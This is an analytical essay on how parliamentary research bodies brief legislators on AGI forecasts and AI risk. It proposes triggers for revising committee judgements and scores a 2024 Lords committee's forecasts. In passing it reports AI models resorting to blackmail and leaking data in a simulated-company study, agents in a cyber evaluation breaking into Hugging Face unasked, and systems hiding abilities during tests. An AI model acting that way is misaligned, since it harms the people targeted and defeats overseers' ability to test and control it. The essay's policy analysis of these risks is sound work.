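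A member learns from the second sentence that executives tend to give earlier dates than researchers, and that even researchers thought a date as early as 2027 was possible. The sentence's weakness is that the analyst has to choose the evidence. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds almost like the same question, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. An analyst who reported only one of these dates could make the researchers look much bolder or much more cautious than they were. The survey is also three years old, its respondents had not seen any of the models that now worry Congress, and only about 15% of the people invited replied. AI researchers aren't disinterested either, since excitement about their field brings them jobs and grants. The analyst could deal with some of this by giving both dates and replacing the survey when a newer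 one appeared.

The third sentence combines a forecast with advice to Congress. The forecast fits the survey. If the researchers' chance rose steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it would be about 16% in 2030. CRS may estimate probable results, so an analyst could defend "probably not before 2030" as objective. But CRS doesn't advise Congress on what to do, and someone who accepted the 16% could still think the money would be better spent on something else. Without the advice, the sentence would follow CRS's rules, but if a company announced in 2028 that it had built AGI, some members would accept the company's definition and accuse CRS of having misled them.

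The weighted version seems the best choice for a public note. It gives members what they need to form their own judgment, and an analyst who faced a complaint could point to the survey. But adding numbers does not fully prevent false balance. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people counts of how many economists agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read one comment from each side had more trouble distinguishing issues on which economists largely agreed from issues that divided them. An analyst who gives the survey result and then quotes one optimist and one sceptic may therefore undo much of the benefit of including the survey.

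CRS's short notes run to two pages, which leaves little room for the weighted sentence. It is about twice as long as the bare one, even without the 2116 date or an explanation of what any of the company heads meant by AGI.

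## Writing a briefing for members: POST and its European counterparts

CRS's two-page notes leave little room to weigh a forecast. POSTnotes, the best-known briefings from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), run to four pages, and POST also publishes longer POSTbriefs. But most stages of making a POSTnote tend to turn a forecast into a range of opinions, which limits how much the extra space helps.

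### How POST makes a note

On an older web page, POST described a parliamentary board that guided its choice of subjects and scrutinised every note before publication. Bournemouth University (2020) reported that in May 2020 the board approved notes on AI and healthcare, vaccine technologies, distance learning and the regulation of product sustainability. Authors and the Head of POST now make most of these decisions. This gives authors more freedom, but if an MP attacks a conclusion, they may not be able to answer that a cross-party board read and approved it.

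All four subjects from 2020 are areas of policy, and a forecast of AI progress would be only background in notes like these. Someone writing about AI in hospitals needs to know what the software might do for radiologists in five years, not when a machine will match people at everything. A note on AGI forecasts would still fit POST's purpose because, as w4mp's *Have you looked at POST's publications recently?* explains, POST often covers subjects before they reach the top of the political agenda. But POST has only 13 permanent staff, eight of whom focus on research across all the sciences, according to the journal article *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026).

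The author then interviews "tens of experts and stakeholders", according to POST's *How to Write a Policy Briefing* (2020). POST's editorial policy gives two reasons for the interviews: to map the evidence and to "balance the interests of different stakeholders". Balancing interests makes good sense for a planning rule that helps builders and annoys residents, but less sense for a forecast, whose accuracy doesn't depend on whose interests it serves.

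POST also says it often includes a variety of views to help Parliament understand the range of opinions. But a range can hide how many people hold each view. Suppose an author interviews 20 people, and 18 expect AGI after 2040 while two expect it by 2028. The author could accurately write that estimates range from 2028 to after 2040, but that sentence would be just as accurate if the numbers were reversed. Giving the numbers would help, though they would partly reflect whom the author knew to ask.

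In 2020 POST promised "rigorous internal and external peer review". Under its current policy, staff review every briefing and outside experts "may" also do so. Reviewers can easily correct a fact, such as the cost of training a model, but they can't correct a forecast that way before its date arrives. A reviewer who disagrees with a forecast will therefore probably ask the author to include the opposite view too, and the author has little reason to refuse.

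The page limit adds to the problem. To be useful, a forecast needs a definition, a date, a method and some account of who made it, which takes a paragraph. A four-page note on a whole policy area usually has room for only a sentence. POST also rarely updates its notes, so authors have good reason to avoid anything that might look foolish in two years.

### What POST has written about AI

POST's main introduction to AI is Devyani Gajjar's *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* (December 2023), a POSTbrief with chapters on what drives progress and what AI can do. Gajjar, who was POST's adviser on physical sciences and digital subjects, reported that experts have "varying views on if, how and when" more advanced AI is achievable.

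That phrase covers three separate disagreements. Two researchers who both expect AGI in 2035 may disagree about how anyone will build it, which hardly matters to a minister, but it is a real problem for the minister if one expects AGI in 2028 and the other in 2060. The phrase also leaves out who disagrees.

POST's January 2024 glossary of AI terms warns that definitions "are not universally agreed" and change quickly. It says AGI "often refers to a theoretical form of AI". CRS analysts also used the word "theoretical", which readers of either document may take to mean far-fetched.

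POST described the pace of AI progress with adjectives rather than measurements. Its January 2024 note on the policy implications of AI began by stating that the technology "is developing at a rapid pace" and appears throughout society in a growing range of everyday uses. The first claim is about capability and the second about adoption, so either could be true without the other. In a separate article, POST wrote of "swift advances" in 2023. Gajjar was more careful that spring in the journal Science in Parliament, writing that AI "seemed to be able to" write essays at a level similar to people's, which at least showed that this was an impression.

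POST has since published a note on AI and employment, which covers how workplaces use AI and how it affects jobs and working conditions (announced in w4mp's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*). It does not appear to have published one on AGI or autonomous systems. When the Lords debated autonomous systems in January 2026, the Lords Library cited POST's 2023 explainer and directed peers to its January 2024 glossary.

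### The Lords Library in July 2023

The library briefings deal with particular debates, so they can't avoid a contested forecast if a peer has tabled a motion about it. For the Lords debate on advanced AI and its risks on 24 July 2023, the House of Lords Library (2023) borrowed the Commons Library's definition of AGI as a system that can undertake any intellectual task a human can, which AI had yet to achieve. It also included the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's proposed test of whether a system could learn the jobs people ordinarily do, from library assistant to roofer.

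Nilsson's test is more concrete than most, but it is much harder to meet than the definition it accompanies. A roofer needs hands and balance, so software that could do all office work would fail the test. A peer could conclude from the definition that AGI was close and from the test that it was far away.

The Library gave no date for AGI, but it did report a dated forecast about jobs and handled it well. PwC, a consultancy, estimated for the government in 2021 that 7% of UK jobs faced a high probability of automation within five years, rising to almost 30% after 20 years, and that lower-paid clerical and routine work was most at risk. The Library then reported newer analysis by "OpenAI itself, the creator of ChatGPT", which found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed to language models. Peers could see who had made each claim, that the two conflicted, and that the second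 came from a company with a commercial interest in language models.

The Library scrutinised other company and consultancy claims less closely. It reported McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and Deloitte's that AI could raise UK labour productivity by 25% by 2035, without giving a sceptical estimate alongside either. Both firms advise businesses on adopting new technology. On AI's wider benefits, the Library quoted a European Parliament article on what AI "could" do for health care, road safety and democracy, but none of these claims had a date.

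The boldest claim in the briefing came from an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories included Elon Musk and engineers from Google and Microsoft. They wrote that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and called for a pause of at least six months on the largest models. For balance, the Library added the view of BCS, the professional body for IT, that bad actors would ignore a pause and gain an advantage. BCS was disputing whether a pause would work, and could have done so while accepting everything in the letter about what AI could do. The page looked balanced, but it included no response to the claim about capability.

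### Loss of control, January 2026

The House of Lords Library briefed members for a debate on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of MI5 warned of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that might evade human control. The briefing explained several ways people could lose control, including by trusting automated decisions too much or because a system hides its abilities during tests.

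It relied mostly on official sources, especially the UK's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the UK's 2023 AI summit had commissioned. It told peers that "experts agree" current systems could not undermine human control, but that some had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so, and that some of those abilities were improving.

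On the future, the Library wrote only that experts disagree about "when, if ever" active loss of control will become a significant risk. Its reason was that nobody knows how fast the relevant abilities will advance, for which it cited a Government Office for Science paper from October 2023. That paper was more than two years old by then, and the Library's own newer sources showed improvement. The Library could have reported how fast the AI Security Institute thought these abilities were improving, or written that it had no measured rate.

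The briefing names no company's forecast, but it does include company research. The Library described "a recent study" in which AI models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information in a simulated company. Anthropic published that study, which tested its own Claude models among others. The findings were bad publicity for the whole industry, but a company that sells itself on safety also benefits when people worry about unsafe AI. Peers needed to know the source and how often the models misbehaved, and the Library mentioned neither.

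The Library's sentence on superintelligence has a similar gap. The Library told peers that there was "debate" about whether AI that outperformed people at all mental tasks could threaten human existence, and cited two opinion articles. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, wrote one in October 2025. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, was lead author of the other, written with academic colleagues, which argued that such fears were overdone. It dates from July 2023, before any of the systems that prompted Lord Fairfax's question existed. A reader who didn't check the footnotes would have assumed that disinterested scholars had written both articles.

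The Library's section on remedies covers recommendations from the Ada Lovelace Institute, ControlAI, RAND and the Center for AI Safety. All four wanted further precautions, and the section cites nobody who argued that the risk was too remote to justify them.

Members then used the material selectively. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, Lord Fairfax opened by thanking ControlAI for help with his speech, so the same group had influenced both the briefing and the speech that began the debate. He quoted the MI5 warning but left out the words "potential future" before "risks". He also cited the chief executives of AI companies, whom the Library had kept out of its briefing, among those who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records that another peer mentioned the Library's "very helpful notes" and asked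 for a shared definition of AGI. The Library had defined superintelligence but not AGI.

The Commons Library has moved away from the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In 2023 its main contrast was between narrow AI and AGI. The summary of Elizabeth Rough's *AI regulation in the UK* (2026) instead distinguishes narrow AI, generative AI and agentic AI, which makes decisions by itself. These categories are easier to apply because existing products fall into each of them. But they compare AI systems with one another, not with people, so they don't help an MP judge a claim about human-level AI. The paper leaves AI safety to a separate briefing. The Library had also published a debate briefing in December 2025, the day before MPs debated AI safety.

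The House of Lords Library has since summarised the debate over a general AI law, in which supporters want protection from "current and future AI risks" and critics fear that regulation would stifle innovation. The two groups may well agree about how fast AI will improve.

### France's parliamentary office

Unlike POST, France's parliamentary office for evaluating scientific and technological choices (OPECST) is run by deputies and senators, who also write its reports. One deputy and two senators, from three different parties, wrote its report on new developments in AI, *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024). Their colleagues examined the report at a meeting on 28 November 2024 (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 198*, 2024) and filed it with the Senate the same day.

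OPECST's short summary, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), begins with a play on the Communist Manifesto in which AI is the spectre haunting the world. The members wrote that AI feeds "irrational anxieties as well as excessive expectations" (quoted from the English version, Sorbonne University's *Parliamentary report*, 2024), whereas a British briefing writer would not call a peer's fears irrational.

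The two reasons they gave in that opening only weakly support the verdict. The first was that the spread of AI was still "quite relative", which describes how many people used it rather than what it would be able to do. The two offices also disagreed about the spread, since POST had told British members ten months earlier that AI could be found throughout society. The second was that specialists knew the technology's outlines fairly well. But specialists can understand today's models and still disagree by decades about when later advances will come, as POST had reported.

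Here are four statements about advanced AI from these bodies, judged on the same points:

| Statement | Names a company's forecast? | Contrary view beside it? | Says which has more support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST, 2023: experts differ on "if, how and when" | No | Yes, unnamed | No |
| Lords Library, 2023: AI "becoming human-competitive" | Attributes it to a letter signed partly by company staff | Only on whether a pause would work | No |
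| Lords Library, 2026: experts differ on "when, if ever" | No | Yes, unnamed | Only for current systems |
| OPECST, 2024: fears irrational, expectations excessive | No | It rejects both extremes | Yes, with little evidence |

OPECST's members could take a side because they answer to voters and have no duty of impartiality. Their position is clear enough for readers to hold the office to it, whereas nobody will ever be able to show that POST's sentence was wrong. But it is easy to reject both extremes without weighing either, and doing so tends to favour whatever lies in the middle.

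The office returned to the subject in its 2025–26 session, where Sabatou and Narassiguin led the discussion. According to OPECST's minutes, the opening speaker told the hearing that some developments were arriving "faster than we imagined". He wanted members to understand the new reasoning models, and how "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, would overtake or even replace LLMs. That is a forecast too, and a disputed one. Its best-known advocate, Yann LeCun, had long been Meta's chief AI scientist. The speaker treated it as settled, so a witness who expected LLMs to keep improving would first have had to dispute the question.

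## Revising a judgement as AI systems change

A British select committee can return to a subject whenever it likes, but normal procedure gives members only two occasions to reconsider a finished report, when the government replies and, sometimes, when the chamber debates it. The government took longer than its usual 60 days to answer the Lords report on LLMs and both reports on AI governance from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

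| Step | Date | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Lords report: government's reply published | 2 May 2024 | 90 |
| Lords report: debate in the chamber | 21 November 2024 | 293 |
| Commons interim report: government's reply published | 16 November 2023 | 77 |
| Commons interim report: committee's final report | 28 May 2024 | 271 |
| Commons final report: government's reply published | 10 January 2025 | 227 |

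The longest wait for a government reply was largely due to a general election. Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, two days after the Commons committee published its final report, and all select committees ceased to exist. Labour then won the election, so new ministers had to respond to a report about their predecessors' policy.

### What the government accepted

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, sent Stowell the government's reply to the Lords report on 17 April 2024. The reply reprinted the committee's ten-point summary, including the findings that catastrophic risks were not likely within three years and that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated. Officials then gave a single answer to all 14 numbered findings on risk. They wrote that the government took its responsibility for reducing AI risks "very seriously" and described the teams doing the work.

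They did not say whether they agreed with the three-year estimate. They described catastrophic risks as those that could lead to "widespread and extreme impacts", without the committee's threshold of 1,000 deaths, so they and the committee may not have been discussing the same kind of event. They also did not mention warning indicators for catastrophe, although the committee had asked for work on these as an immediate priority.

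The government did endorse one of the committee's judgements about the future, that LLMs would bring a transformation comparable to the invention of the internet. The committee had made this claim without a footnote. By November, Stowell and another peer were repeating the comparison in the chamber. A government's agreement can make a claim look better supported than it is, and here the government had offered no new evidence.

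The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) came out on 2 May. Stowell replied the same day, calling the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. Donelan's answer of 16 May, published by UK Parliament, dealt with copyright, competition, regulatory capture and research funding, but did not return to the likelihood of a catastrophe. This is understandable, because publishers and musicians had a grievance to press, and nobody loses money when a forecast becomes outdated.

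In response to the committee's worry that officials relied on outside experts, Donelan wrote that the government had brought expertise in-house, and that the AI Safety Institute had researchers and engineers "with experience from leading AI companies". Hiring people from the industry is an improvement on consulting their employers, because the institute's staff answer to ministers and must declare conflicts of interest. But these declarations won't reveal whether staff still share their former colleagues' assumptions.

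### Ten months later in the House of Lords

The Lords debated the report on a motion to "take note" of it, so members could comment on the committee's findings but not amend them. In the House of Lords transcript, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), most speakers spent more time on copyright, computing power and regulation than on risk.

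Stowell, who opened, said that "our overall assessment looks sound". She reasoned that AI would neither solve all the world's problems nor cause widespread unemployment or the collapse of society. Fewer than ten months had passed, so this was weak support for forecasts about three years. She also said that AI had made "huge advances" in maths and reasoning within a few months, that it was becoming more able to work autonomously, and that the speed of change was astounding. The committee had seen a realistic possibility of game-changing leaps, and Stowell, its chair, now seemed to be describing something close to one. She concluded that the country needed better early warnings of biological attacks and destructive cyber weapons, but did not say whether the advances had changed the committee's estimate of the danger.

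Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent. But he thought the risk still needed a regulatory response, because AI could pose an extinction risk and superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than present ones. He could therefore accept the three-year judgement and still reject the advice not to be distracted by longer-term dangers. Lord Kamall, who had been on the committee, attributed the judgement to its witnesses, who he said believed catastrophes were unlikely in the next few years. The committee's footnote shows that this was a generous description of what they had said.

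Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who was not on the committee, was the report's sharpest critic on risk. He pointed out that seven of its 259 paragraphs covered existential risk, and said that ruling out a disaster for three years was not very reassuring to anyone who hoped to live longer than that. The second criticism was slightly unfair, because the committee had also judged a disaster highly unlikely within ten years. He made a stronger point when he quoted the report's hope that concerns would decline as understanding grew, and replied that he was not happy to rely on hope.

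Strasburger also argued that an irreversible disaster is worth paying to avoid even if it is improbable, much as people insure their houses against fire. This argument does not depend on a date for superintelligence, so it still holds when forecasts change. However, how much insurance people buy depends partly on how likely they think a fire is. Without even a rough probability, a minister who agreed with Strasburger could justify spending almost any amount.

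In the debate, Lord Griffiths also recalled a disagreement within the committee. Its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, had urged members at the outset to keep a positive focus while recognising that there were negatives. Griffiths had dissented because some of the implications of the science worried him. He did not say that the advice had changed any finding, and an adviser may reasonably warn members against dwelling on lurid scenarios. But the advice concerned emphasis rather than a technical matter, and Wooldridge gave it before the committee had heard the evidence.

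Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who spoke mostly about the NHS, gave the best reason to revise the report. He said there were already "new data points" on where LLMs were heading. He said developers were shifting their attention from training models on ever larger datasets to what happens when a model answers a question. They were also training models on images, video and audio, so he suggested that people stop calling them large language models.

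The first of these changes affects forecasts of progress. A developer pays for training once, but a model that works through a problem in many steps uses more compute for every answer. If the extra compute produces better answers, the model's abilities can improve without a larger training run. The committee had based much of its account of future trends on the cost of training and the supply of text. Both could still matter, but a forecast based only on them could miss a large part of the improvement. Tarassenko did not draw this conclusion, and no one who followed him asked whether the committee's forecasts needed to change.

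Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered for the government. As a former chief scientific adviser, he had told MPs in May 2023 that everyone had been surprised by what large models could do. He now said that experts hotly debated the existential threat. He cited Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought the fear "preposterously ridiculous"; Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it was time to confront the danger; and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had "a balanced view".

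Two of these three people were senior figures at companies that build AI, and Vallance gave the middle position to one of them, Hassabis. The view he attributed to Hassabis was about how to manage the technology, not how dangerous it is, so it could not settle the disagreement between the other two. Vallance also mentioned that the AI Safety Institute had that week published a detailed report on its pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The report was the newest official evidence on capability available to the House, but no one discussed its results.

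### The Commons committee's two reports

The Commons inquiry began in October 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and ran until May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The committee published an interim report because rapid development had made the debate over regulation "less theoretical". Readers can see what members changed by comparing the inquiry's two reports, published nine months apart.

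| Subject | Interim report, August 2023 | Final report, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "Some people think" AI is a major threat to human life; if so, governance must protect national security | It may not be an immediate concern, but ministers should not ignore it |
| General nature of AI | People instruct a tool and use what it produces | Human overseers may be no match for a powerful, complex model |
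| Legislation | A tightly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech | New laws if existing powers and voluntary commitments prove insufficient |

In *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee collected opinions on existential risk and did not choose between them. It quoted a newspaper article by Ian Hogarth about "God-like AI" and an interview in which Matt Clifford, a government adviser, said that models expected within two years could be dangerous enough to kill many people. It contrasted these with the views of Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of Meta, who warned that a focus on AGI crowded out discussion of other outcomes, and a magazine editor, who suggested that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is".

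Pineau's point was about how people spend their attention, so she and Hogarth could both have been right. The editor was joking, so the remark wasn't evidence. The committee had better material in a submission by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Richard Moulange of Cambridge, who described specific routes to harm, such as new biological weapons and the undermining of nuclear deterrence. It had also heard from Michael Cohen, a researcher who works with the Oxford professor Michael Osborne. Cohen compared dangerous AI to a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would really kill everyone. He argued that if every country understood this, none would race to press it. The comparison helps show why a shared assessment of the risk matters, though it assumes that everyone would believe the same evidence.

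The interim report was much firmer about AI in general. Members wrote that nobody should view it as magic, or as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". These are separate matters, and a system could make decisions for itself without feeling anything. The sentence also fits poorly with the evidence on the preceding page, where Osborne said that current systems were very far from human-level intelligence, but also that the technology had repeatedly and vastly exceeded reasonable expectations. His evidence supports describing the tools of 2023 with confidence, but being cautious about what might follow.

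The committee's description of AI as something that would "inform, assist or augment" human activity also resembles what Microsoft had told it. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft manager, called AI "a co-pilot, not an autopilot", meant to augment what people do. The likeness doesn't prove influence, and others were saying the same thing. But Microsoft had just invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had good reason to reassure MPs that its products would not replace workers.

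By its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had moved some way from this view. Members still hoped that AI would complement human activity, but accepted that the workings of some models would remain unexplainable and that a "human in the loop" might be inadequate for such models. They therefore wanted regulators to concentrate on testing what models produce. The committee was able to take in new evidence quickly while drafting, as it relied partly on an international expert report dated 17 May 2024, six days before members agreed their text. That report found that researchers could not explain in an understandable way how general-purpose models reach their outputs. The committee also cited the Lords report on the same point.

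Its view of existential risk changed less. Its earlier summary reported that "some people" were worried, while the later one advised ministers not to ignore the danger but to focus policy mainly on the present. In February the Lords committee had told ministers not to let exaggerated concerns distract them. Both committees put present problems first, and their advice differed mainly in which mistake it warned against. Neither committee's summary gave a probability for existential risk or said what would make members change their minds.

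The committee softened its demand for legislation while becoming more doubtful about human oversight, which is harder to explain. By then the government had set up the AI Safety Institute and accepted that binding rules would eventually be necessary, which may have made a bill seem less urgent. But the committee also reported claims that the institute was struggling to get access to developers' future models, and called this "a major concern" if true. If the voluntary system did not give the institute that access, the committee had a reason to want a bill sooner.

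With an election approaching, the committee tried to make its final report "futureproof". This made sense for its advice on regulators' powers and budgets, and the committee described its own solutions as provisional. Futureproofing is less clearly useful for a judgement about risk. A later committee could not check the claim that a risk "may not be an immediate concern", because no test result or event would clearly contradict it.

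ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph of the interim report, after the committee asked it for a 100-word introduction to a report on AI governance. Members printed it to show that AI was useful but not yet a perfect substitute for existing methods. They did not open the final report the same way. One prompt is weak evidence, but giving the same task to the best model of May 2024 would have taken almost no effort and shown MPs some of what had changed.

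### From forecasts to incidents, 2025–26

The new government's reply, published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), came in January 2025. By then ministers had promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most advanced models. Vallance had told the Lords that these would address the systems "coming tomorrow", not those already on sale.

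A year later the government was still relying on the institute's work with AI laboratories and its growing experience. In the Lords debate on controlling advanced AI on 8 January 2026, the minister said that the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament. This was a big improvement on 2023, when MPs had to depend largely on professors, companies and newspaper interviews. But the number of tests doesn't show how dangerous the models were, and members needed the results over time to judge whether an old finding still held.

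On 20 May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked ministers whether they should review the voluntary approach. Westminster Brief records that she asked because the institute's analysis before release had not prevented xAI's Grok model from producing more than three million sexualised images. The minister replied that the law already made a number of these cases illegal and that the government would enforce it. Dodds was responding to harm that had already happened, but the next MP asked about recent advances in AI's ability to find and test software vulnerabilities and was worried about what they might lead to.

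In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, based the call on rights. A case like this can rest on what existing systems do to people, so a committee can ask for legislation without settling how capable AI will become or when AGI will arrive. But a law written for today's harms may fit later systems badly, so members would still need evidence about capability to decide how often to update it.

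### Testimony and the record

On 6 October 2026 Jason Kwon of OpenAI answered questions at an Australian parliamentary hearing about the company's handling of a breach of a government website. A committee can check much of this kind of testimony against emails and system logs, which record when staff noticed the problem, whom they told, and whether they changed anything afterwards. The website's owner also has records that the company does not control. If the two sets of records disagree, members can ask about the discrepancy.

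Axios reported in September that Senator Hawley had opened a probe of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An executive who told senators that OpenAI had recognised the problem immediately would have to explain those dates. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the attack in August, so senators did not have to rely on the company's account alone.

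If an executive predicts that AI will do most research by 2028, two senators could read every document the company owns and still reasonably disagree about whether the prediction will come true. They could check only its basis, such as whether the executive quoted a test result correctly, whether internal plans assume the same date, and whether the company told investors something different. These checks are worth making because a witness who fails them deserves less trust, but a sincere and accurate witness can still be wrong about the future.

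Incidents provide some evidence about capability. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could break into a real company's systems, which is better evidence than an executive's opinion that they might. But members could not tell from a single event how fast such abilities were growing, or how often agents would behave this way outside an evaluation. Incidents may also draw too much attention to the last thing that went wrong. A committee that waits for an incident before reviewing its judgement will learn about the most serious risks too late.

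### Setting triggers in advance

The Lords committee could have published a short list of events that would make it reopen particular findings. For its 2024 report, the list might have looked like this:

| Trigger | Finding to reopen |
|---|---|
| Twelve months pass | Every forecast with a time limit |
| Developers find a new way to improve models | Trends in cost, data and compute |
| Independent tests show that a model can plan and finish a week of skilled work | Existential risk within ten years |
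| AI agents break into an organisation that nobody told them to attack | Catastrophe "not likely" within three years |
| A leading developer denies official testers access before a release | Any reassurance based on a lack of warning signs |

These triggers are only illustrations, but several would have occurred. Within ten months, Tarassenko described a new way to improve models. The Commons committee reported the institute's alleged difficulties with access less than four months after the Lords report. The Hugging Face attack fell within the three years if they are counted from the report's publication. Each trigger would have required only a fresh look, and members might have kept their original view.

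Some triggers for revising a judgement should allow a committee to become less worried. The Lords committee hoped that concern about existential risk would decline, and it could have said what would justify that, such as two years without much progress on long-term planning or a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities. Without such triggers, members would reopen findings only when the news was bad, and their estimates of the risk would tend to drift upwards.

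Parliament already has suitable procedures for revising a judgement. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee can hold brief "non-inquiry sessions" to revisit earlier topics without writing another report. Wiggin's *Government responds to House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee’s follow-up* describes a full follow-up on digital regulation that the committee published in December 2021. A two-hour session with the AI Security Institute and one independent critic would probably be enough for most triggers.

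Committees change, though. Knight had to judge a report he had not helped to write, and an election can abolish a committee. Members could therefore print the triggers in the report and ask the government to accept or reject each one in its reply. They could also ask the institute to write to the chair whenever a test result crossed a threshold. The institute suits this role because it sees models before the public does. But it belongs to a department that also promotes the AI industry, so the committee should also be able to act on outside evidence.

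Thresholds can also fail for technical reasons. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was a lower bound of 16 hours, so a committee that had set its trigger at 40 hours of work on METR's scale could not have known from that result whether the model had passed it. The safest rule is to treat the failure of the measure as a trigger too, since members who can no longer measure an ability have lost their grounds for saying it is still out of reach.

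## Checking the Lords' forecasts against events

Most of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's forecasts about LLMs run until 2 February 2027, three years after it published its report. There is now enough evidence to score them, though a late event could still change a verdict. The committee gave no date for some of its claims, and the table applies the same three-year period to those.

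Epoch AI, the research group whose cost forecast the committee quoted, has since published much of the evidence on the technical claims. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 126, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored about 159.

| Claim, with paragraph number | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
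|---|---|---|
| Models will get "bigger and more capable" (16) | Scores rose a lot, but some leading models used far less compute than others | Partly |
| A leading model could cost $600 million to $3 billion to develop (17) | Compute estimates fit the range only on some assumptions about price | Cannot tell |
| Smaller models will offer attractive alternatives (19) | Models that run on consumer chips match the best models within a year | Held |
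| Open models are unlikely to outclass the best closed ones (20) | They trail by about four months on average | Held |
| Some improvement is "highly likely" in areas such as complex tasks (22) | METR's task length rose from minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours or more | Held |
| Game-changing leaps are a "realistic possibility" (24) | No agreed test of "game-changing" | Cannot tell |
| Some automation of model development may occur (25) | Anthropic reports a lot of it | Held |
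| Developers will exhaust high-quality public data (26) | Developers keep their data secret | Cannot tell |
| Imminent, widespread unemployment is not plausible (66) | None so far, though young workers in exposed jobs are doing worse | Held |
| Immediate security harm will be minor to moderate (114) | No reliable count of harm | Cannot tell |
| The immediate concern is easier crime, not new kinds of risk (128) | Mostly right, but AI agents attacked organisations unasked | Partly |
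| Catastrophe is not likely within three years (140) | None | Held so far |
| Existential risks will almost certainly not materialise within three years (155) | None | Held so far |
| They are highly likely not to within ten years (155) | The period ends in February 2034 | Cannot tell yet |

No claim has clearly proved false, but the committee worded several so cautiously that they could hardly be false. For example, "Some automation of model development may occur" would have been true if one engineer had used a chatbot to write part of a training program.

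### Compute, cost and data

Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 computing operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 24 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and it implies growth of a little under fourfold a year, the same rate as Ian Hogarth's forecast of up to a millionfold in a decade. But Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released a month later, took only about three times as many operations as GPT-4.

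Despite the extra compute, Grok 4 did not outperform GPT-5 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147, with overlapping margins of error. Moonshot, a Chinese company, scored 148 in January 2026 with Kimi K2.5, which took about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute to train. Epoch labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative", and Moonshot built its model later, so it could learn from other developers' discoveries. Still, the comparison supports the committee's remark in paragraph 24 that there was no predictable relationship between improvements to inputs and problem-solving ability.

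Leading developers rarely publish what a model cost, so the cost forecast can only be checked roughly. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training cost at about $79 million. At the same price per operation, Grok 4 would have cost about $1.9 billion, well inside Epoch's range of $600 million to $3 billion. But chips improve, and if xAI paid a quarter as much per operation, it would have spent about $470 million, below the range. Even at GPT-4's price per operation, GPT-5 would have cost only about $250 million.

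Including the cost of staff, trial runs and failed experiments would raise all these figures, and the committee did not say which of these costs counted as "developing" a model. Epoch lists no compute estimate for newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The forecast may well have come true, but members would need to see a company's accounts to confirm it.

The forecast about data is even harder to score. Epoch expected developers to use up high-quality public text within three years, then turn to lower-quality sources or more innovative techniques. Developers did adopt new techniques, especially reasoning models, but they may have done so because the techniques worked, not because the text had run out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, reports that training data per active parameter in open models grew about threefold a year between 2022 and August 2025.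 (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.) Developers must therefore have been finding more data, creating it artificially, or training models on the same text more times. GAO could not get the companies to describe their training data even in private interviews, so a committee would probably struggle too.

### Open models

The committee forecast that open models would not outclass closed ones "if judged on a suite of benchmarks". Epoch AI's index is such a suite, and the forecast has held on it. Epoch measures how far open models trail by the time they take to match a closed model's score. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months.

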